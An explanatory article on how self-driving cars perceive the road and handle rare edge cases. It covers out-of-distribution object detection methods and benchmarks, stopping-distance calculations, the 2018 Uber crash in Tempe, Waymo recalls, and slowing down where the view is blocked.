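# Edge cases in self-driving perception, and whether rare scenarios should shape safety priorities

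## What an edge case is and how a driverless car perceives the road

A driverless car drives itself, with nobody on board ready to take over. Its driving system consists of sensors, computers and software. Engineers create much of the software through machine learning. They record a great deal of driving, label what the recordings contain, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. Eventually the car meets something the recordings did not cover. An edge case is a situation that is rare in, or missing from, the data engineers used to train and test a driving system, even if people find it common.

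SAE, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a level 2 car as one that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road throughout. A level 4 car needs no human attention within certain limits, and a level 5 car can go anywhere driving is legal. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that people hail with an app, are level 4 cars. Their limits make up the operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which a driving system is supposed to work.

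An operating domain can shrink as well as grow. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, described the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow every lane at once. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injury or collision. It then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

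### Who runs driverless services

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Even without freeways it provides more than half a million rides a week, by the company's own count in Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. In February the figure was 400,000 across six metropolitan areas. By the end of October the company was in 15 cities and listed 15 more as next, Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported. (The 13 areas and the 15 cities are probably the same territory, since some areas take in more than one city.)

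The firmest numbers come from California, where operators must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September and 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, nearly half of them with no passenger aboard. Fleet size is less certain because Waymo does not break it down by city. The best available figures are Bloomberg's estimates, which the blogger Mario Herger (2026) repeated in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. They add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them in San Francisco.

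In China, the search company Baidu runs a driverless car service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from Baidu's results that the service's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had passed 390 million in total by the end of October. The quarterly figure is about 21 million miles, well short of what Waymo drove in California alone. Baidu also counts 30 cities, but that number is not comparable with Waymo's 15 because it includes places such as London, where Baidu is still testing its cars.

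Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. On 2 December the company announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not specify whether the total includes trips with a human supervisor. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no pedals or steering wheel, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers.

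### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car is going down a city street just after school has let out. The school is on the right, behind a row of parked cars, and a school bus is waiting on the left. The lane ahead is empty.

The sensors take their readings first. Cameras record colour and texture, which the system needs to recognise traffic lights, signs and brake lights, but a single camera image gives distance only indirectly, and glare or darkness degrades it. Lidar fires pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres there and back, and the object is 30 metres away. Many thousands of these echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarse, but it works through rain and fog, and the shift in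 the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. Many systems also carry a detailed map that engineers prepared in advance. Russell Ong, who manages products at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that anything that confounds the sensors or the map is a problem.

Perception is the part of the driving system that turns these readings into a description of the road and what is on it. Detection software marks out each object and labels it as, for example, a bus, a parked car or a pedestrian. Tracking software links the detections from one instant to the next to estimate each object's speed and heading. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical result as a model of the surroundings that includes a map of free space, the area with no obstacles. On the school street, the free space runs straight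 ahead.

A human driver would slow down anyway. Ullrich and colleagues compare the school street with a motorway scene in which traffic has backed up in the right-hand lane and the next lane is clear. Perception detects much the same free space in both. On the motorway, the car can reasonably use it. Outside the school, children may come out between the parked cars, and even the legal speed limit may be too fast. The scenes differ in what their objects mean together. The date matters too, since the risk on the same street is different on a public holiday. Engineers use the term comprehension for interpreting a scene in this way, a step between perception and planning. Ullrich and colleagues judge that humans are still better at it.

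Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Nobody can know what a child on the pavement is about to do, so current methods produce several possible futures and give each a probability, for illustration nine in ten that she stays put and one in ten that she steps out. Planning then compares possible paths and speeds and picks one that keeps clear of where others are likely to be, obeys the law and still makes progress. A controller converts that choice into steering and braking, and the chain starts again. At ten passes a second, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour moves about 1.3 metres between passes.

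How engineers connect prediction to planning affects how assertively the car drives. If the forecasts assume that other road users will react to the car's plan, the car drives more assertively because it is planning for them to give way, and it drives more cautiously if the forecasts leave that reaction out. Much current research aims for an approach between the two.

Errors in one stage carry into the next. If detection misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't forecast that person's movement and planning treats the space as empty. But the car can also do the wrong thing when perception is flawless, as the school street example shows. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, makes a similar distinction. He told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with hard perception cases, such as someone walking down the street with a disco ball,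 and that the trickier cases require reasoning about how people behave.

Engineers can test separate modules against their own specifications and replace one without checking the whole system again. An end-to-end system gives up some of this advantage. It uses a single large model trained to go from sensor readings to a driving path, so perception, prediction and planning become stages inside one network or stop being distinct stages. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, expects such models to be more flexible in unfamiliar scenes. Ullrich and colleagues worry that they are harder to check and explain. Both views are probably right.

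### Gaps, outliers and odd combinations

The term "edge case" is older than driverless cars. In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that appears when one variable reaches an extreme. A corner case needs several extremes at once, like a loudspeaker that distorts only at full volume, with the bass turned up, on a humid day. A driving example might be low sun on a wet road with worn lane markings, if the car could have handled any one of the three alone. With n variables, each at its minimum or maximum, there are 2ⁿ combinations of extremes, which is about a thousand for ten variables and about a billion for thirty. People who write about driverless cars often use "edge case" for both kinds of problem, and usually mean more loosely a situation that is rare or strange.

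Statistics has a more exact term, "out-of-distribution", for a situation unlike the data on which engineers trained a model. The standard example is a car that was trained only on data from sunny days and then drives in rain. Rain changes both the camera images and the way the car responds to the brakes.

In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, separates several things that the term "edge case" tends to lump together. He pictures the training data as points on a chart, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls in the gap between the clusters, and the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both clusters, where the model has nothing to extrapolate from. More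 data would help in both cases. Without it, a response between those for dry and wet roads might be good enough on the damp road, but a flooded road doesn't fall between two conditions the model has seen.

A dry road made slippery by oil spilled from a lorry is, strictly speaking, in-distribution. It belongs to the ordinary dry-weather driving that the training data were meant to represent, but it is so rare that the sample happened to contain no examples of it.

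Koopman's hardest examples contain only familiar things. One involves a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any good training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is a construction worker holding it up, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The objects are the same in both cases, but the correct behaviour is different. A high-visibility jacket, nearby roadworks or the place where the foot of the pole meets the ground can help distinguish them, but the jacket may be missing and the roadworks may be round the corner. Similar cases arise near schools. A car should stop when a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but not when the paddle is hanging at the guard's side, and it should ignore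 a stop sign printed on a pupil's T-shirt.

A combination of this kind would be hard to spot as an outlier in the chart of wet and dry days, because each of its ingredients falls well inside a cluster and only the combination is new. The usual remedy of collecting more data works poorly here, since nobody can list the possible combinations in advance.

### Rare for people and rare for the machine

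Carlson described edge cases to Tech Brew as odd or unique examples that a driver is unlikely to meet in regular driving. The article therefore excludes the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses as too common. Koopman instead judges by whether the training data contain enough examples of something, regardless of how often people see it. Heavy parkas and summer are both ordinary, but a data set may contain no parkas in summer. If a company keeps its test cars away from construction zones, high-visibility vests will be scarce in its data, although commuters see them every week. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks.

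Brooks made much the same observation years before robotaxis were common, drawing on situations that residents of his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would not find unusual. On the narrow one-way streets there, a stopped vehicle blocks the road completely, and the right response depends on why it has stopped. A driver who is texting needs a gentle toot and a plumber's van may deserve a loud one, but any toot is rude outside a home for the elderly where someone is helping a frail passenger out of a car. Behind a rubbish truck, the best choice is to turn off at the next side street, because the truck will stop again in a few yards, whereas a delivery van probably won't. One morning Brooks found the only legal way out of his street closed for construction, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street rather than sit there.

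The November order against Waymo fits the same pattern. Construction closures are routine for human drivers, but the regulator complained that Waymo's cars kept entering them. Only Waymo can check whether such closures are scarce in its training data.

That last point exposes a weakness in Koopman's definition. He holds that if a driverless car makes a mistake and no equipment has failed, it has by definition encountered an edge case, because the mistake shows that its training was insufficient. He admits that some people object, and they have a point, because if every software error counts as an edge case after the fact, the claim that edge cases decide safety is nearly true by definition. The claim is more informative if someone can say beforehand which situations the data lack, how often cars will encounter them, and how severe the consequences will be.

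### The dispute

"Autonomous vehicle safety is won or lost on the so-called edge cases," Koopman writes. People who would prioritize these cases argue that rare events have a heavy tail, meaning that each is improbable but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of the risk, and that a car that cannot handle them is not safe. Others reply that people die on the roads because drivers look at their phones, drink and speed, and that a car that does none of these things saves lives now. They argue that tuning it for freak events leads to a local maximum, a design that no small change improves although a quite different design would be better. Their strongest evidence comes from Waymo, which counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, as Nusca reported.

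## Detecting objects the car was never trained to recognise

How much weight rare events deserve depends partly on how well a car already handles them. An unfamiliar object in the road is a good test because the right response is usually clear once the car has noticed it. In ordinary traffic, road debris was a factor in more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures from the American AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

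### No entry for "something else"

Much perception software sorts what the sensors pick up into a fixed list of classes. A common list for street scenes has 19 of them, including road, building, car, person and vegetation. For every pixel of a camera image, or every point of a lidar scan, a neural network computes one raw score per class, known as a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

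pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities add up to one however strange the object is, and the software picks the class with the highest probability. It must therefore label an armchair as one of the 19 classes.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar model labelling an armchair in the road as road surface. This error is especially dangerous because the car's planning system treats road surface as drivable. A model trained by Nekrasov and colleagues labelled a chair as a vehicle, with high certainty. That label is also wrong, but a car would probably stop for a vehicle.

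Detectors that draw a box around each object may also draw no box around an unfamiliar one, because during training they learn to treat everything without a label as background.

Nekrasov and colleagues tried adding a class for everything else, trained on the parts of the recordings that fall outside the 19 classes, but it was close to useless on lidar scans of roads with odd objects on them. Li and colleagues argue that these leftovers are mostly a few repetitive things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so the network learns to find those and is no better at finding armchairs.

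### Measuring unfamiliarity

The cheapest remedies leave the classifier alone and look for signs of doubt in its outputs. One of the oldest takes the largest probability, the maximum softmax probability, and subtracts it from one:

anomaly score = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

If the network gives an object 40% for car, 35% for person and 25% for building, the score is 0.6. Engineers can treat anything that scores above a chosen threshold as unknown. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses a version of this score as a first pass, then examines every image patch that scores above 0.1 more closely in a second stage.

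Unfortunately networks are often confident and wrong, and softmax throws away some of the evidence. Take three classes with logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first class 94%. Now subtract 10 from each logit. All three raw scores have collapsed, yet softmax still gives the first class 94%, because only the differences between logits affect it. An energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

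The energy is −4.1 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, and a higher energy means a less familiar input.

Such scores work much better when engineers also train the network for the job, which requires examples of unknown objects. Li and colleagues manufacture them. They take ordinary lidar scans and raise patches of road by a smooth random pattern, which leaves lumps that resemble nothing in particular. They also give each known class a partner output that stands for "not this class", and compute

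S = log (Σ exp(z) over all outputs / Σ exp(z) over the known classes)

The score is near zero when the known classes dominate and large when the partners do. A learned weight then corrects for class imbalance, since road and building points far outnumber bicycle points and a fixed formula tends to work best for the common classes. On the hidden test scans of STU, the lidar dataset that Nekrasov and colleagues built, this raised average precision from about 5 to 61. Average precision measures, out of 100, how well a method ranks anomalous points above normal ones.

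Another family of methods looks inside the network, at the list of numbers (the feature vector) that it computes for each point before it settles on a class. Familiar objects produce vectors in familiar regions. The usual measure of how far a vector x lies from normal is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In this formula, μ is the average of the normal vectors, and Σ is now a matrix, not a sum, that records how their components vary together. Suppose two features each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and in normal scenes they rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4 and 80, respectively. The second is much larger because its features have moved in opposite directions, which almost never happens in normal scenes.

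In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a second network to reconstruct the feature vectors of normal scenes, then apply the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. Scoring points by the size of the error alone gave an average precision of 69 on STU's validation scans. Using the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 76, and adding evidence from the previous few scans raised it to 84.

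*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates a full probability density over feature vectors. An anomaly is then any region of the image to which the density model assigns a low likelihood.

All of these methods can miss an ordinary-looking object that is in the wrong place. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. Koopman's examples of familiar ingredients in new combinations pose the same difficulty. Mu and colleagues argue that researchers made the problem worse by pasting foreign objects into street scenes as training examples, because a network can then succeed by spotting odd textures. Their training set instead has more than 6,000 images in which they moved ordinary street objects onto the road. Training on it helped with large anomalies, but their method remained weak on very small ones.

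### Letting regions go unclaimed

Some newer networks escape the softmax trap because they propose regions first and then name them. Each proposed region q has a mask value m_q at every pixel, close to 1 where the region covers the pixel and close to 0 elsewhere, and a probability c_qk of belonging to class k. The support for class k at a given pixel is

Pₖ = Σ_q c_qk m_q

These values need not add up to one. If no region includes the pixels of an armchair, every Pₖ there stays near zero. A method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives pixels a high anomaly score when every Pₖ is low.

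RbA does well on photographs, with an average precision above 90 on the two main camera tests. When Nekrasov and colleagues adapted it to lidar, it scored less than 1. RbA works only if the network leaves unfamiliar objects unlabelled, but the researchers found that the lidar network often gave them a known label with high confidence, perhaps because the objects sat in familiar surroundings.

### Testing only whether something is there

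Geometric detection tests only whether something solid occupies the space ahead, so a car can avoid an armchair without identifying it. Lidar makes this test almost direct, since a cluster of echoes from half a metre above the road means that something is standing there.

Two cameras side by side can do similar work. A nearby object shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one does, and the distance is

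Z = f B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With cameras 30 cm apart and pixels of 0.03 degrees, an object 75 metres away shifts by about 7.6 pixels. An error of half a pixel moves the estimate by about 5 metres, so stereo vision gets vague at long range.

Engineers often combine such measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the ground around the car into small cells and stores the odds that each cell is occupied. Each new measurement multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of occupancy based on that measurement alone. If a cell starts at even odds and three independent echoes each give p = 0.7, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

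Geometric detection doesn't rely on a list of classes, so it can detect an armchair as readily as a car. Low objects are harder, because the software first has to separate obstacles from the road surface. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many small objects. A typical object in their dataset is less than a metre high and returns fewer than 50 lidar points in a scan of about 100,000. Geometry alone also gives little help in telling a rock from a plastic bag, and a car that stops for every bag will hold up the traffic behind it.

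### Lists written in words

Open-vocabulary models use text descriptions instead of a fixed list of object classes. They build on networks such as CLIP, which engineers train on pictures and their captions until a picture and a matching description produce similar vectors. The software measures how well an image region with vector v fits a description with vector t by computing the cosine of the angle between them, v·t / (|v||t|). An engineer can add "mattress" or "ladder" to the descriptions by typing the word. The comparison can also detect anomalies, because a region that fits none of the usual descriptions is suspect.

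*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a rise in average precision from 46.0 to 69.5 on a set of small road hazards. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0 on the same kind of test when its prompts also describe unusual objects. However, somebody has to think of those descriptions, so the method still depends partly on people anticipating what the car might encounter.

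Delić and colleagues instead prompt a large segmentation model with words for the normal background ("road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky") and cancel any alarm inside the regions it returns. This removes many false alarms, such as one over a drawing on the road surface. On the smallest obstacles it made their false-positive rate worse, possibly because the model labelled some of them as road. Their method also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 65 mph travels more than 220 metres.

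General vision-language models, which can describe a scene in sentences, can leave out important things when given a narrow instruction. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compared what such models report under open and narrow instructions. When asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, compared with nearly all cases when asked for everything significant. The effect was weaker but still present in 36 written driving scenarios. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and a written scenario is very different from a camera feed. Still, a driving system that queries such a model only about the vehicle in front might get no warning of another hazard, such as a ladder.

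### How well the methods score

Researchers compare these methods on a few public benchmarks. Lost and Found, from 2016, contains stereo images of small hazards placed on five streets. Fishyscapes reuses some of those images and adds a second part with objects pasted into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track of web photographs with anomalies anywhere in the scene, and another of obstacles staged on the road.

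Lidar benchmarks came later. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 drives past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. They staged 68 of the drives on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to call a halt if a vehicle approached. In the other two, they came across the objects by chance. *DriveOSS*, a lidar dataset that appeared in October 2026, makes position an explicit criterion. It counts an object outside its 19 known classes as an anomaly if the object is on or right beside the drivable surface, and leaves out benches and bus shelters further away.

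The two standard measures both start from a ranking of pixels or lidar points by anomaly score. Precision is the share of flagged points that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous points that the method flags. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision sums up the whole curve:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. If a method ranks five points and the two anomalous ones come first and third, its average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 83 out of 100.

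The false-positive rate at 95% recall is a more practical measure. It is the share of normal points that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so a lower rate is better.

These are the strongest results from 2025 and 2026:

| Benchmark | Test material | Average precision | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
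| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 382 staged images | 95.5 | 0.04% | Delić and colleagues |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 web images | 96.6 | 2.5% | Mu and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 275 staged images | 93.6 | 0.5% | PixOOD, in Mu and colleagues |
| STU, validation scans | 1,960 lidar scans | 90.0 | 0.08% | Jiang and colleagues |
| STU, hidden test scans | 8,022 lidar scans | 61.3 | 3.3% | Li and colleagues |

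Progress has been quick. PEBAL, a leading method in 2022, scored 5 on the obstacle track. On Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) comes within half a point of the best average precision and has a false-positive rate of 0.06%.

The problem may be nearly solved for large objects close to a camera, but other results are weaker. Li and colleagues' own method scored 74 on STU's validation scans and 61 on the hidden ones, so the 90 that Jiang and colleagues report on the validation scans might well drop on the hidden ones too. Delić and colleagues tested their method on a larger benchmark, ISSU, after training it on a different collection of street scenes, and its average precision on road anomalies was about 30. They also tested PixOOD on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images and got 41, but Mu and colleagues list 94. The two papers cite different versions of PixOOD, which may account for some of the gap.

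Scoring by points also overstates how well the methods work. A nearby chair can return 300 lidar points and a distant bucket five, so the chair counts sixty times as much in the score. When Li and colleagues counted whole objects on the hidden scans, and required a detection to overlap the object by at least half, their method found 26% of them. The equivalent figure for Jiang and colleagues on the validation scans is 66%. These percentages probably understate how useful the methods are, since a poor outline may still be enough to make a car brake. Counting objects is still more relevant to safety than counting points, because a car has to avoid each object however few points it returns.

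### A piece of tyre at 65 mph

Distance matters as much as accuracy. A car at 65 mph travels 29 metres a second. Suppose its driving system needs half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, and then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a = 29 × 0.5 + 29²/(2 × 7) ≈ 14.5 + 60 ≈ 75 metres

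A piece of tyre 20 cm across, seen from 75 metres, spans about 0.15 degrees. If each camera pixel covers 0.03 degrees, the tyre is about five pixels wide. Lidar may do worse, because beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 26 cm apart at that distance, and a flat strip of rubber can lie between them.

Passengers would not want a car to brake at 7 m/s² for every scrap of rubber. At a gentler 3 m/s², the braking distance grows to 140 metres and the total stopping distance to about 155. At that range, the same piece of tyre spans 0.07 degrees, or two and a half pixels. Changing lanes may take less room, but the next lane must be clear and the system must notice the tyre in time to check.

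STU's scoring stops at 50 metres because one of the main sets of training scans has no labels further out. A car travelling at 65 mph that first detects an object at 50 metres will still be doing about 41 mph when it reaches the object, even with hard braking. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at about 52 mph or less. The lidar scores in the table therefore provide evidence about town driving but rather little about motorways.

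### Misses, false alarms and phantom braking

All these methods produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the car treats something as an obstacle. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. False alarms cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes, sometimes hard, for something that is absent or does not matter.

Because anomalies are so scarce, even a tiny false-positive rate can flag more normal points than anomalous ones. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, of which 50 belong to an unknown object. At 95% recall, a method flags about 48 of the 50. With the best false-positive rate on STU, 0.08%, it also flags about 80 normal points. At 3.3%, the rate on the hidden test scans, it flags about 3,300 normal points per scan, and a lidar typically produces about ten scans a second.

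Software can discard most false detections by requiring flagged points to form a cluster and persist from scan to scan. If one scan in 10,000 still contains a convincing false obstacle, a car making ten scans a second will register three or four an hour. Waiting for three scans in a row would eliminate nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but it would delay detection by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 6 metres. Real errors tend to repeat, however, because the shadow or heap of wet leaves that caused a false detection in one scan is still there for the next.

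Where the threshold belongs depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If hitting the object would be 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. Needless hard braking can injure passengers and lead to a collision from behind. Easing off gently is much less harmful, so it is justified on weaker evidence. This makes a staged response attractive, in which the car slows a little when it suspects an object and brakes hard once it confirms one. But a gentle response has to begin early, when the piece of tyre is two and a half pixels wide and the evidence is weakest.

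Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. Jiang and colleagues compared their reconstruction method with a more conventional classifier, setting both to flag 0.1% of normal points. The reconstruction method detected at least part of 249 of the 678 objects that the classifier had missed completely, and the classifier detected 68 of the 497 that reconstruction had missed. When they trained the two together and merged their scores, the false-positive rate at 95% recall fell to 0.08%, from 0.31% and 0.54% for the separate branches. Combining cameras, lidar and radar helps for a similar reason, to the extent that the sensors make different mistakes.

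### The Uber crash in Tempe

Worry about false alarms influenced how Uber designed the software in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph. The report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

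The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds lidar detected her and the label changed to "other", which the system used for unknown objects. A second later it changed back to vehicle. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the label switched several times between vehicle and "other". It changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and back to bicycle at 1.2 seconds, this time with her directly in the car's path.

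The wrong labels might have mattered little if the software had used them differently. It predicted where an object was going from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class, but it discarded the past positions each time the class changed. A newly relabelled object therefore had no history and often no estimated motion. The system predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that the object would travel along the neighbouring lane, as traffic normally would. The software therefore treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects, nearly all of them standing still or heading up the road.

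The formula used for the piece of tyre gives a stopping distance of about 39 metres at that speed. A car travelling that fast covers 39 metres in roughly two seconds, and this one had almost three times as long. A tracker that ignored labels and followed an occupied patch of road from one scan to the next would have had a fair chance of showing the patch moving towards the car's lane.

A one-second delay in emergency braking used up the remaining time. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. By then no permitted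 amount of braking could prevent the collision, and the software did not brake at full strength merely to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator, whom Uber relied on to catch such failures, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This claim rests on Uber's own replay of a known crash, but it fits the timeline. Herzberg's crossing could be called an edge case for the system, because its design made no allowance for people crossing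 away from crosswalks, but people cross roads that way every day.

### Waymo's truck, gates and pole

Waymo's cars have had milder, related failures, which are on record because Waymo has to file a recall when it finds a safety defect. These recalls are software updates to cars Waymo owns.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* concerns an incident in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a Waymo car made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed facing backwards. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises the defect as inaccurate prediction of how a towed vehicle will move, and lists 444 affected systems. The car needed to detect that this truck was not going where trucks normally go. As in the Uber case, it did not need a new label for the object, since pickup trucks are familiar. Waymo had updated all the cars by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the recall.

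Collisions with gates and chains are a closer example of the unfamiliar-obstacle problem. In May 2024 NHTSA was already investigating 22 reports of unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars when it identified further incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. CBS News counted 16 reports of collisions with gates, chains and similar objects from December 2022 onwards in its story on the recall that followed. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect geometrically because it is a few centimetres thick and most laser pulses pass above or below it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 systems with software that predates a 7 November 2024 release, so the fix had been in use for six months before the filing.

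The utility pole is the most instructive of the three. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 systems, and *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) quotes the conditions under which a car could hit a pole. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. It had to be in the car's intended path, for instance while the car was pulling over, with no other objects nearby that the car would avoid. The perception system also had to give it a "low damage score". Waymo's cars evidently estimate how much harm hitting an object would do, presumably so that they can drive through leaves and litter without braking. The software had detected the pole but rated the potential harm as low. Waymo changed the software and the map. It has since filed recalls over school buses and road works, and its *Part 573 Safety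 Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that could detect a flooded lane on a fast road, slow down, and still drive into it.

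## The ball in the street: inferring a hazard that is still hidden

If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a driving system like Waymo's should give it a low damage score, because running over a ball does hardly any harm. But a good driver brakes even though the lane beyond the ball is empty, because a child may be chasing it.

As an invented example, suppose cars pass a row of parked vehicles a million times. On ten of those passes a child runs out, and in two of the ten a ball comes first. On eight other passes a ball rolls out and nobody follows it. The chance of a child running out on any one pass is 1 in 100,000, but once a ball has appeared it is 2 in 10. This is 20,000 times higher and easily enough to justify hard braking. However, eight of the ten children run out with no ball ahead of them, so a car that is careful only when it sees a ball will be unprepared for them.

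*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the ball to illustrate social commonsense, which it places on the highest of three levels of driving skill. It argues that weak reasoning is becoming a bigger obstacle for driverless cars than weak perception. That may be true in general, but a car can handle the ball without commonsense by slowing down wherever something blocks its view. Alternatively, its software can learn from recorded driving that people brake when a ball appears, or a vision-language model can infer, by reasoning in words, that a child may run after it.

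### Slowing down wherever the view is blocked

Engineers call the hiding of one road user or object behind another an occlusion. The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the piece of tyre also gives a safe speed for driving past one. Let d be the distance from the front of the car to the child's crossing point at the moment the child comes into view. The car stops in time if its stopping distance is no longer than d:

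vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Suppose the child appears 12 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 m/s². If braking starts after half a second, the car can stop in time from up to 9.9 m/s, or about 22 mph. If it starts after 1.5 seconds, which is closer to what a surprised person might need, the limit is roughly 8 mph lower, at about 14 mph.

Exceeding the safe speed by a little has a large effect. The speed u at which the car hits the child is given by

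u² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

At 25 mph, only 3 mph too fast to stop in time, a car with the half-second delay hits the child at about 13 mph. At 30 mph, it hits the child at about 23 mph. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres at 30 mph before braking, and so hits the child at full speed.

| Distance at which the child appears | Safe speed with a 0.5 s delay | Safe speed with a 1.5 s delay | Extra time per kilometre compared with 30 mph (0.5 s delay) |
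|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 9 mph | 4 mph | 184 s |
| 6 m | 14 mph | 8 mph | 84 s |
| 12 m | 22 mph | 14 mph | 26 s |
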